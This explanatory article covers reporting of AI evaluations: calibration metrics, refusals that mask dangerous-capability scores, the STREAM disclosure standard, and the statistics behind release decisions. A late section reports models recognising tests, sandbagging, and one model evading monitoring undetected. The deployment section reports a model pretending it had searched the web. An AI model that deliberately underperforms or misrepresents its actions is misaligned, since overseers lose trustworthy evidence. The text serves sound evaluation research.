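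Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of the newest Google models tested. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The paper's conclusion that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated has little support, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (82.7%), ties for the best Brier score at three decimals. Better evidence that accuracy and calibration can differ comes from the models that scored worse than random guessing despite reasonable accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's stated confidence was useful, since its Brier score was better than the 0.143 it would have received by always stating 82.7%.

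On the unknowable questions, the best models gave about 25% confidence but were right much more often than that, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues call underconfidence. The gap could also mean that some wrong options were easy to rule out, in which case the questions were not fully unknowable.

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The overconfidence was greater on hard tasks, and on the easiest tasks the models were underconfident. A single calibration figure therefore depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the model, so we should expect poor calibration on a hard exam.

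### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark that publishes a calibration figure next to accuracy. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the method in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Each model is prompted for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and another model, o3-mini, grades the answer. The calibration measure is root mean square (RMS) error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The worked example has an RMS error of √(0.6 × 0.20²) = 0.155 but an ECE of 0.12, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable.

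The table combines results from that paper with later ones from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The last column shows the approximate error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
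| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second on the current leaderboard | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First on the current leaderboard | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Calibration error has more than halved since GPT-4o, but some of that drop comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. The first-place model's calibration error is 39, only six points lower than if it had claimed certainty every time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the difference is three points. The second-place model has the lowest error on the leaderboard, 20, so it must be distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, or at least stating much lower confidence. Scale Labs ranks models by accuracy alone, so this low error doesn't affect the model's position. Sonnet 5.5,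 in fourth place, has no calibration figure.

The benchmark exaggerates older models' overconfidence because it includes only questions that several leading models failed when it was built. Wrong answer keys may add to the problem. In July 2025, an investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, appeared the same month, and Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% of them correctly. At that accuracy, a model that always claimed certainty would have a calibration error of only about 20, so the last column of the table will matter more as scores rise.

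### What developers publish

In a review dated September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures for nine model families, but they had retrieved the Claude Sonnet 4.6 card in May. Their finding is therefore good evidence about common practice until the spring of 2026, but no evidence about the cards for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

The counts of wrong and uncertain answers in Anthropic's 2026 cards don't measure calibration, because they don't compare accuracy at different levels of confidence with the confidence itself. Readers of newer cards should look for an ECE, a Brier score or a plot of accuracy against confidence, along with the signal used to measure confidence. Without any of these, they can't check a claim that a model is "well calibrated".

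### Long answers and agents

All the measures above need a single answer that is right or wrong, but a summary of an insurance policy may get nine points right and one wrong. Token probabilities don't help much, because "within 30 days" and "no later than 30 days" mean the same thing but have separate probabilities. Some researchers sample several answers and group them by meaning before measuring agreement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this a starting point and regard confidence in long answers as an open research problem. An evaluator can reduce a long answer to pass or fail, as programming benchmarks do by running tests on the code, but this hides the difference between a small error and a complete failure. A calibration figure from short questions does not apply to summaries or reports.

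Researchers at Princeton University report that most AI agents cannot distinguish the tasks they will complete correctly from those they will fail. They tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 in more than 500 benchmark runs, asking each agent to assess its own confidence and comparing this with the outcome. A company that relies on such an agent to ask for help when it is likely to fail will miss many failures. Agents have improved a great deal since those models, and the study cannot show whether they have also become better at judging when they will fail.

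Some of the difficulty comes from agents behaving differently from one attempt to the next. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running every task several times. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores only 0.16. Even if that last agent knew its success rate exactly and said "70%" before every attempt, its Brier score on the task would be 0.21. Reporting consistency next to calibration helps distinguish an agent that misjudges its chances from one whose results vary between attempts.

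Checking confidence only at the end of a task also misses the intermediate steps. When one model plans, another searches and a third acts, the later models build on an overconfident mistake in the plan as if it were correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend measuring calibration at the intermediate steps too.

### Differences between languages

Most of these results come from tests in English. Grimbly compared English with 16 African languages on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions that professional translators put into each language. The main results come from seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When confidence was taken from token probabilities, the AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, which is not far above chance. Accuracy in the African languages was about half that in English.

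The AUROC gap between English and the African languages has two possible explanations. The models' confidence may be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the African languages, or the questions may be harder for the models in those languages, and confidence separates answers poorly on hard questions in any language. Grimbly first kept only the hardest English questions, until accuracy in English was as low as in the African languages, and the AUROC gap almost disappeared. Grimbly then compared questions that were equally difficult in English, and between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so this second comparison couldn't settle the question. Grimbly recommends publishing both the raw gap and one adjusted for difficulty.

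Under either explanation, the consequences are serious for someone deploying a model. Suppose a company wants the error rate in an African language to be no higher than the model's normal error rate in English, so it lets the model answer only the questions it is most confident about. On average, the model could answer 7.6% of all the questions. If its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 50.8% with the same answers.

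Recalibrating the confidence figures separately for each language cut the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. Judged by ECE alone, this would look like a large improvement, but the share of questions that the models could safely answer stayed at 7.5% because the answers were still ranked in the same order of confidence. This is the strongest case for reporting AUROC, or coverage at a fixed error rate, as well as ECE.

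Stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.56 compared with 0.43 for token probabilities on the same questions. An evaluator choosing between the two signals from English results alone would have missed this difference. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap at equal difficulty.

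The study is limited because its models are small by current standards, four of the seven belong to the Qwen family, and all the questions are translations. But other research is consistent with its findings. Grimbly cites one study in which a single confidence threshold accepted requests in English more often than in other languages, and another that found abstention can widen differences in accuracy between groups of people.

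### Reporting by group

A model can score well overall and still serve one group badly. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 1,000 questions are in Spanish, and Model A now gives its confidence as a percentage instead of marking doubtful answers. It gives 97% for the 850 answers it previously left unmarked and 55% for the 150 it marked as doubtful. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the insurer's results, and the ECE uses ten equal-width bins.

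| | All questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 92.6% | 67% |
| ECE | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.132 |
| Brier score | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.190 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Wrong answers at 97% confidence | 10 of 850 | 1 of 790 | 9 of 60 |

The overall ECE is lower than the ECE in either language because, at 97% confidence, the model is slightly underconfident in English and overconfident in Spanish, and these errors partly cancel when the insurer pools the two languages. Nine of the ten confident mistakes are in Spanish. An employee who trusts a "97%" will be wrong about once in 800 times in English and about once in seven in Spanish.

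Small groups give unreliable figures, which is an objection to reporting by group. The 85% accuracy behind the Spanish "97%" comes from only 60 answers, so it is uncertain by about nine points either way. ECE also tends to come out too high in small samples, because chance differences add to it instead of canceling. These are reasons to publish the counts and collect more Spanish questions before launch, but they don't justify relying on the overall figure, because in this case nine tenths of the answers behind it are in English.

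The insurer should split its results by any group of staff or customers that might get different answers, starting with language. Ravikumar suggests the same check for abstention. Alongside the table, the insurer would record that the signal is a stated percentage, attach the exact request, and report how many replies had no usable figure. It would also publish the confidence and grade for each question so that readers can change the bins or check other groups.

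## Reporting tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers usually want their models to score well, but on a test of knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, a low score is reassuring because the developer can cite it as evidence that the model is safe to release. Anything that lowers the score without reducing what the model knows, as refusals and weak elicitation can, makes the model look safer than it is.

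### How refusals can hide what a model knows

Suppose a developer writes 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses and decides in advance that a score below 50% would rule out the ability it is worried about. The model as sold answers 30 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and refuses the other 50. Its score is 30%, well below the limit, but it scored 60% (30 / 50) on the questions it attempted, which is above the limit.

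Even the 60% is uncertain, because it comes from only 50 answers and chance alone could move it about 14 points either way. The refused questions are also unlikely to be a random half of the test, since the model probably refused the ones that looked most dangerous. Those could be harder than the rest, or the model could know them especially well. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 80%.

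The developer can narrow this range by testing a "helpful-only" version, which has neither safety filters nor learned refusals. In this example, suppose that version answers all 100 questions:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Score on all questions | Score on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30% | 60% |
| Helpful-only | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

The 60% figure underestimated the model's ability, and the developer can no longer rule that ability out. The 70% figure could also be too low, because removing refusals sometimes damages a model. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. Testing both versions and reporting both results is safest.

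A test for dangerous knowledge should include a run that forbids abstaining. A model that says "I don't know" may really lack the knowledge, but someone planning an attack could still ask for its best guess. In the open-rubric experiment, forbidding abstention raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy.

### Refusals in SecureBio's tests

SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release and with the biological content filter switched off. On a test of practical knowledge about high-risk human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Two older models scored higher on the questions they answered, but SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Opus 4's score therefore covers less than a tenth of the questions.

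The adjustment can be large even when refusals are fairly rare. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on a test of specialist biology after SecureBio left out the roughly 16% of questions the model refused. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would have lowered the score to about 53%.

A refusal can also contain useful help. On tasks that involved designing proteins, GPT-5.5 often wrote that it could not help and then offered a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original requirements. On one task, every run included a refusal, yet the model still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score leaves out any run with a refusal statement, so this task had no corrected score. A report that counts only refusals makes such a model look safer than it is, so reports should also include how often a refusal came with a partial solution.

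SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a June 2026 test in which models had to get around the screening that companies use when they make DNA to order. The version meant for release refused outright, while the helpful-only version set a record, although the method it found would be inconvenient to use in practice. Testing only the release version would have shown that its safeguards worked on this task, but not what someone could do after bypassing them.

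The difference can be even greater when a developer blocks a whole subject. Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5 refuse nearly all biology questions, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A biology score from that product would have revealed little about the model's knowledge of the subject.

Safeguards need their own test, in which refusing can be the right answer. SecureBio ran one on GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's limited release. The model answered 99% of the harmless requests and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best systems.

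### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark in its model report. They revised the standard after feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and nonprofits. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so usually no more than 23 apply to one test.

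Each criterion has a minimum level, worth half a point, and a full level, worth one point. A report scores zero on a criterion if it omits any part of the minimum. The information must be in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere. In the table, the requirements listed for the full level are in addition to those for the minimum, and the last column marks the criteria that bear on refusals, uncertainty or provenance.

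| Criterion | Minimum | Full level | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(i) Purpose | The kinds of attacker, weapon and AI ability of concern | Which of these the test covers, why it is a good measure, and its main limits | |
| 1(ii) Meaning of a score | Whether the test could give strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability | The score thresholds, the reasons for them, and when evaluators chose them | |
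| 1(iii) Example | One question and answer, without hazardous details | Whether the question is typical | |
| 2(i) Size | Number of questions used | Size of the original test and how evaluators chose a subset | Provenance |
| 2(ii) Format | Type of answer, such as multiple choice | Unusual scoring rules and changes to the designer's method | Provenance |
| 2(iii) Answer key | The designers' affiliation, and their qualifications if they work for the developer | Quality checks and treatment of ambiguous questions | Provenance |
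| 2(iv-a) Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number, recruitment and training | Provenance |
| 2(iv-b) Human grading | Instructions, and whether graders knew whose answers they were marking | Graders per answer and how they settled disagreements | Provenance |
| 2(iv-c) Human agreement | A general statement | A statistic, or an explanation of why none is suitable | Uncertainty |
| 2(v-a) Grader model | Name of the model | Any modifications | Provenance |
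| 2(v-b) Automated grading | Instructions and basis for the marks | An example prompt, and how the evaluator combined repeated marks | Provenance |
| 2(v-c) Check on the grader model | Whether evaluators compared it with people or another model | A measure of agreement, or the reason for not checking | Uncertainty |
| 3(i) Model version | Which versions match the released model, and which had full safeguards | Estimated difference in ability if evaluators did not test the released version | Provenance, refusals |
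| 3(ii) Safeguards | The safeguards, and whether evaluators removed them or tried to bypass them | The safeguards on each version, the effort spent on bypassing them, and the effect of refusals | Refusals |
| 3(iii) Elicitation | Prompting, sampling, tools, harness and any extra training | Example prompts, time and length limits, temperature, and details of the extra training | Provenance |
| 4(i) Score | A suitable summary figure | The exact number, and the reason for any figure other than the average | |
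| 4(ii) Margin | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of runs | Uncertainty |
| 4(iii) Other conditions | Whether evaluators varied the main conditions, and the results | Whether the report includes the highest score obtained, and whether anyone checked for leaked questions | Refusals, provenance |
| 5(i-a) Human participants | Number and expertise | Recruitment and likely bias | Provenance |
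| 5(i-b) Human scores | A summary figure | Its margin, and differences from the model's test | Uncertainty |
| 5(i-c) Human test conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives and time spent | Provenance |
| 5(ii-a) No human comparison | The reason | Evidence for the reason | |
| 5(ii-b) Other comparison | Earlier models' scores or expert judgments | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties | Uncertainty |
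| 6(i) Conclusion | The level of ability or risk, and its effect on decisions | The weight of each test and of other evidence | |
| 6(ii) What would change it | Results that would have led to a higher risk rating | Whether the developer registered these in advance | |
| 6(iii) Forecast | Likely gains from better elicitation over 3–6 months, and what they imply | Reasons, and when a model in the family might reach a threshold | |
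| 6(iv) Time to interpret | A general statement | A rough number of days | |
| 6(v) Disagreements | Whether any notable ones arose | What they were and how staff handled them | Uncertainty |

Criterion 3(ii) matters most for interpreting a low score, but it requires developers to report the extent of refusals only at its full level. A report could meet the minimum level and still leave readers unable to work out the 60% in the example above. A developer should publish the refusal count even if it provides nothing else from the full level.

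Elicitation matters because attackers may work harder than evaluators did to draw out a model's capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which better tools, prompts and harnesses each raised a model's scores to the level of much larger models. They also recommend publishing the highest score along with the average, since a single dangerous answer can do harm. Leaving out the best run can hide a capability that the model shows only occasionally.

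A low score is also stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the test is easy. In a hypothetical example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test as strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, because the real work is much harder than the test. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has those skills, so further testing is needed.

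Like Audit Cards, STREAM measures only disclosure, so a high mark does not mean that the model is safe. It also has no criterion for calibration. A model with reliable confidence figures could be more dangerous than another with the same test score, because someone following its laboratory advice would have a better idea of which steps to trust.

### Three reports from 2025 compared with STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers marked most of the benchmarks separately, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their marks to the companies for comment. Only one person did the first round of marking for Gemini, because of a lack of time.

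Results varied between companies and between tests in the same report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any Claude 4 test was 11 of 23, and for any Gemini test it was 5 of 19. When the best example of each criterion is taken from across the reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met and 8 were fully met. The developers could therefore have improved their reporting considerably by adopting one another's practices.

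None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in enough detail, and specifying which results would have led to a different conclusion.

The omissions affected how readers could interpret the scores:

- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)
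- OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later used its recommended version, in which a model must find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.
- Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing one. Readers could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a series of steps.

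All three authors had helped to write STREAM, and they accept that others might mark the reports differently. The reports came out before the standard, so they show common practice at the time rather than a failure to follow agreed rules. Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 review, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, lists no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1 model.

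### Reporting in 2026

STREAM's first version still appears to be the latest, although McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise it. Reed and colleagues called for similar comparisons of newer reports, which have changed in some ways. In November 2025, the institute's next review, also titled *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), credited Anthropic with describing its elicitation, its use of helpful-only versions of its models and its comparisons with people.

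The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, does well on criterion 3(i). Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the tests used the final versions unless noted otherwise, and each section identifies which of the two it covers.

The card is less clear on criterion 3(ii). Anthropic says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has "no safeguards" and in another that it has "more permissive safeguards". Anthropic also used a separate helpful-only version for some tests. Mythos itself refuses some harmful requests, so a reader needs to know which version produced a low score.

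On criterion 6(i), Anthropic states its conclusion and how it affected its decisions. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It kept the biological safeguards it used for Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, adds that none of the expert reviewers considered the model a world-leading expert, and that the model's hard-to-catch mistakes were one reason for Anthropic's conclusion.

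Anthropic held this judgment "with some uncertainty", the kind of statement criterion 6(v) calls for. In June it had been more explicit about the previous model, Mythos 5. It called its judgment on new weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Reporting only that the model was below the threshold would have hidden how close the decision was.

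One result outside biology shows why criterion 6(ii) is useful. On a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. That may be right, but readers can judge such a decision better if the developer says beforehand which results would change its assessment. STREAM allows a developer to reinterpret a result later, as long as it says so.

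Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, so a report should say how evaluators checked for this, how often they found it, and whether it could have affected the scores. Models may also sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming. Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of sandbagging in Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. If a model can do this, a monitoring result that shows no sandbagging is weaker evidence that none occurred.

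Practice remains uneven across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The index gives xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety overall.

### What developers should keep private

Publishing everything about these tests would create its own risks. An information hazard is a detail that could help someone cause harm, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard. An attention hazard arises when a report draws attention to a dangerous idea people might otherwise have ignored.

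The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, suggests three levels of disclosure for biological tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* assigns information to these levels as follows, with an asterisk where the right level may depend on the results.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, field of biology, general methods, participants, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
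| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis\*, elicitation techniques\* |
| 3 | Those responsible for preventing the harm, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data, private datasets |

Information can move between tiers. A developer might tell more people about a weakness after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

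The forum and STREAM agree more than they disagree. Both call for one example question, with details such as the name of a virus removed. All three developers in the 2025 comparison left one out, so secrecy alone is a poor explanation. The forum also considers it generally safe to publish risk levels before and after safeguards. A refusal count would reveal little more, and the tiers don't rule it out.

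STREAM and the forum differ most on elicitation. STREAM requires a detailed public description, while the forum puts the techniques in Tier 2 because they could show people how to draw out more of a model's capabilities. The forum acknowledges that many experts favor publishing them and suggests, as a compromise, that a developer could publish the hours spent and the general approach. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. STREAM's exception is the better solution when elicitation is the main reason to believe a low score, because the number of hours spent does not show whether the elicitation was done well.

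If developers publish full details of reassuring tests but only a risk level for worrying ones, outsiders will have the least evidence about the most dangerous models. But those are also the cases in which details could do the most harm. Some experts consulted by the forum argue that developers should be more open when they claim a model lacks an ability, since others need to check the claim and there should be less to hide.

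Someone also has to decide what counts as hazardous, and a developer has a commercial interest in that decision. SecureBio bases its redactions on a list of requests that it thinks models should refuse, advice from academics, nonprofits and governments, or both. It also publishes corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

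## Moving from reported figures to a decision to deploy

Someone has to use the figures in a report to decide whether to release a model. Suppose the insurer now wants an assistant that answers customers directly and passes to staff any question it declines. The managers will release it if at most 6% of its answers are wrong. In a test of 1,000 questions, it attempts 700 and gets 35 wrong. Its error rate on those 700 is 5%, which is under the limit, but the managers can't yet conclude that it qualifies.

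### Why 5% does not show that the rate is below 6%

The test questions are a sample of what customers might ask, and another sample could have produced a different number of errors. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true error rate. If the insurer repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 35 errors in 700 answers, the interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.9%. It includes values both below and above the 6% limit, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant meets the limit.

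These figures come from the Wilson formula, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval over the more common p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3.4% to 6.6% here. The choice matters more in small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the common formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail, while the Wilson interval includes error rates of up to 16%.

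Both formulas treat every question as independent. If the insurer wrote seven questions about each of 100 policies, an assistant that misreads one policy may get several of its questions wrong, so the 700 answers contain less information than 700 independent ones would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for such clusters can make the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) more than three times as large. If it were only one and a half times as large here, the interval would widen to about 3.1% to 8.0%.

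Many published results have no uncertainty interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

### How many questions the insurer needs

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats a release claim as a hypothesis test. Evaluators assume that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and approve the model only if the results make that assumption implausible. They can err by releasing a model that is too unreliable or by holding back one that is reliable enough.

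If the managers require the whole interval to be below 6%, the assistant can make at most 29 errors in 700 answers. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 6% would pass only about 2% of the time, but one with a true rate of 5%, which is below the limit, would pass only about 17% of the time. To give the second assistant an 80% chance of passing, the insurer would need about 4,200 attempted answers, or 6,000 questions if the assistant still attempts 70% of them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators do this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, when they choose a benchmark.

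Requiring the whole interval to clear the limit means that the managers will not deploy the assistant if the evidence is inconclusive. That seems right when customers will rely on its answers about their insurance. For a tool that suggests email subject lines, the managers could reasonably accept weaker evidence.

### Errors the grader misses

So far the count of 35 has been exact. If a language model marked the answers, some errors may be missing from it. Feng and colleagues relate the rate the grader reports to the true rate:

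reported rate = f + (c − f) × true rate

Here c is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and f is the share of correct answers that it marks as wrong. Suppose people check the grader on 400 other answers and find 20 wrong. The grader caught 16 of these, so c is 0.8, and it marked no correct answer as wrong, so f is 0. A reported rate of 5% therefore corresponds to a true rate of about 5% / 0.8 = 6.25%, which is over the limit.

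The 80% is uncertain because it comes from only 20 wrong answers. Feng and colleagues' method allows for both this uncertainty and the missed errors, and it would lower the maximum number of reported errors from 29 to 20. They also show that when a grader is poor enough, it adds nothing and evaluators do better to rely on the smaller set of answers that people marked.

A model grader's marks need correcting even when they agree closely with people's. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest, for many measures of agreement, when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo advises researchers never to run statistical tests on uncorrected marks from a model.

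### Accuracy on a benchmark and on questions like it

An error rate of 5% can describe only the questions tested or all questions of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

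Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different uncertainty. If the assistant gave identical answers every time, the insurer would know its benchmark accuracy exactly after one run. The insurer would still be unsure of the generalized accuracy, because a different set of questions could have given a different score. The managers care about future customers, so they need the generalized figure and its wider interval.

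Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They compared ordinary averages with generalized linear mixed models, a standard statistical method in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

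log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

For example, a model with an ability of 3 has about an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 1. Fitting this formula to all the results gives an estimate of each model's ability and each question's difficulty.

The method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from an ordinary average, but with narrower intervals. The usual formula for an average's margin of error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the lower-scoring model could do just as well on new questions. Small leaderboard gaps are often unreliable for similar reasons. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not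 statistically significant.

The statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which an average combines. The tested models scored about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, they tended to be consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the logic task, they were less consistent when repeating a question. If the assistant's errors follow the table pattern, the insurer can look for the types of question that cause them and send those to staff. If they follow the logic pattern, the insurer could ask the assistant each question twice and compare the answers.

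The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, though evaluators can check some of them. Arawjo notes that the analysis covers only answers marked right or wrong, so it doesn't apply directly to partial credit. Generalized accuracy also extends only to questions similar to those in the benchmark, so if customers ask harder ones, even a correctly calculated interval doesn't apply to them.

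### A test that is easier than real use

Suppose 560 of the 700 attempted questions were simple and 140 were complex, such as questions that involve two policies. The assistant got 17 of the simple ones wrong (3.0%) and 18 of the complex ones (12.9%). In the test, 20% of its answers were to complex questions, but call records suggest that the share will be 40% with real customers. The expected error rate is then

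0.6 × 3.0% + 0.4 × 12.9% = 7.0%

The assistant is now over the limit, although none of its answers has changed. The new estimate is also less certain, ranging from roughly 4.6% to 9.3%, because it depends heavily on only 140 complex questions.

Reweighting corrects for the mix of topics but not for differences in how people write. Staff who write test questions tend to include the details needed for an answer, while customers often leave them out. *RealSWE* (2026) measured this effect in programming by rewording benchmark tasks as realistic user requests. All seven models solved fewer tasks after the rewording, and models with nearly equal scores on the original wording differed more on the new one.

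The insurer could avoid much of this problem by drawing its questions from real customer emails and calls. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that did this for requests involving software tools. The company matched its test to real traffic by subject, number of tools, stage of the conversation and number of steps.

OpenAI has checked how well such tests predict behavior after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the older model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the new replies and later compared the rates with those in actual use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast was for a model using its browser as a calculator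 while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The misbehavior was much rarer than the assistant's errors, so the insurer shouldn't expect its own forecast to be off by the same factors. The insurer can learn more from the largest misses, most of which came from differences between the test setup and the live product and had little to do with changes in what users asked. It should therefore copy the live tools and settings as carefully as it samples the questions.

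### The cost of the 300 unanswered questions

The managers' rule covers only attempted answers. An assistant that answered only the 300 easiest questions and got 6 wrong would pass with an error rate of 2%, but it would leave 700 customers waiting. The rule also needs a minimum coverage or a penalty for each unanswered question.

If each question that staff answer costs $6, 1,000 questions cost $6,000 without the assistant. With it, staff answer 300 for $1,800, which saves $4,200. The 35 errors cancel that saving if each costs the insurer $120 on average. If the error rate were 6.9%, the top of the interval, the assistant would make about 48 errors and the break-even cost would fall to about $87 per error. This calculation leaves out the assistant's running costs and any mistakes that staff make. The confidence threshold from the scoring rules reflects the same trade-off for a single answer.

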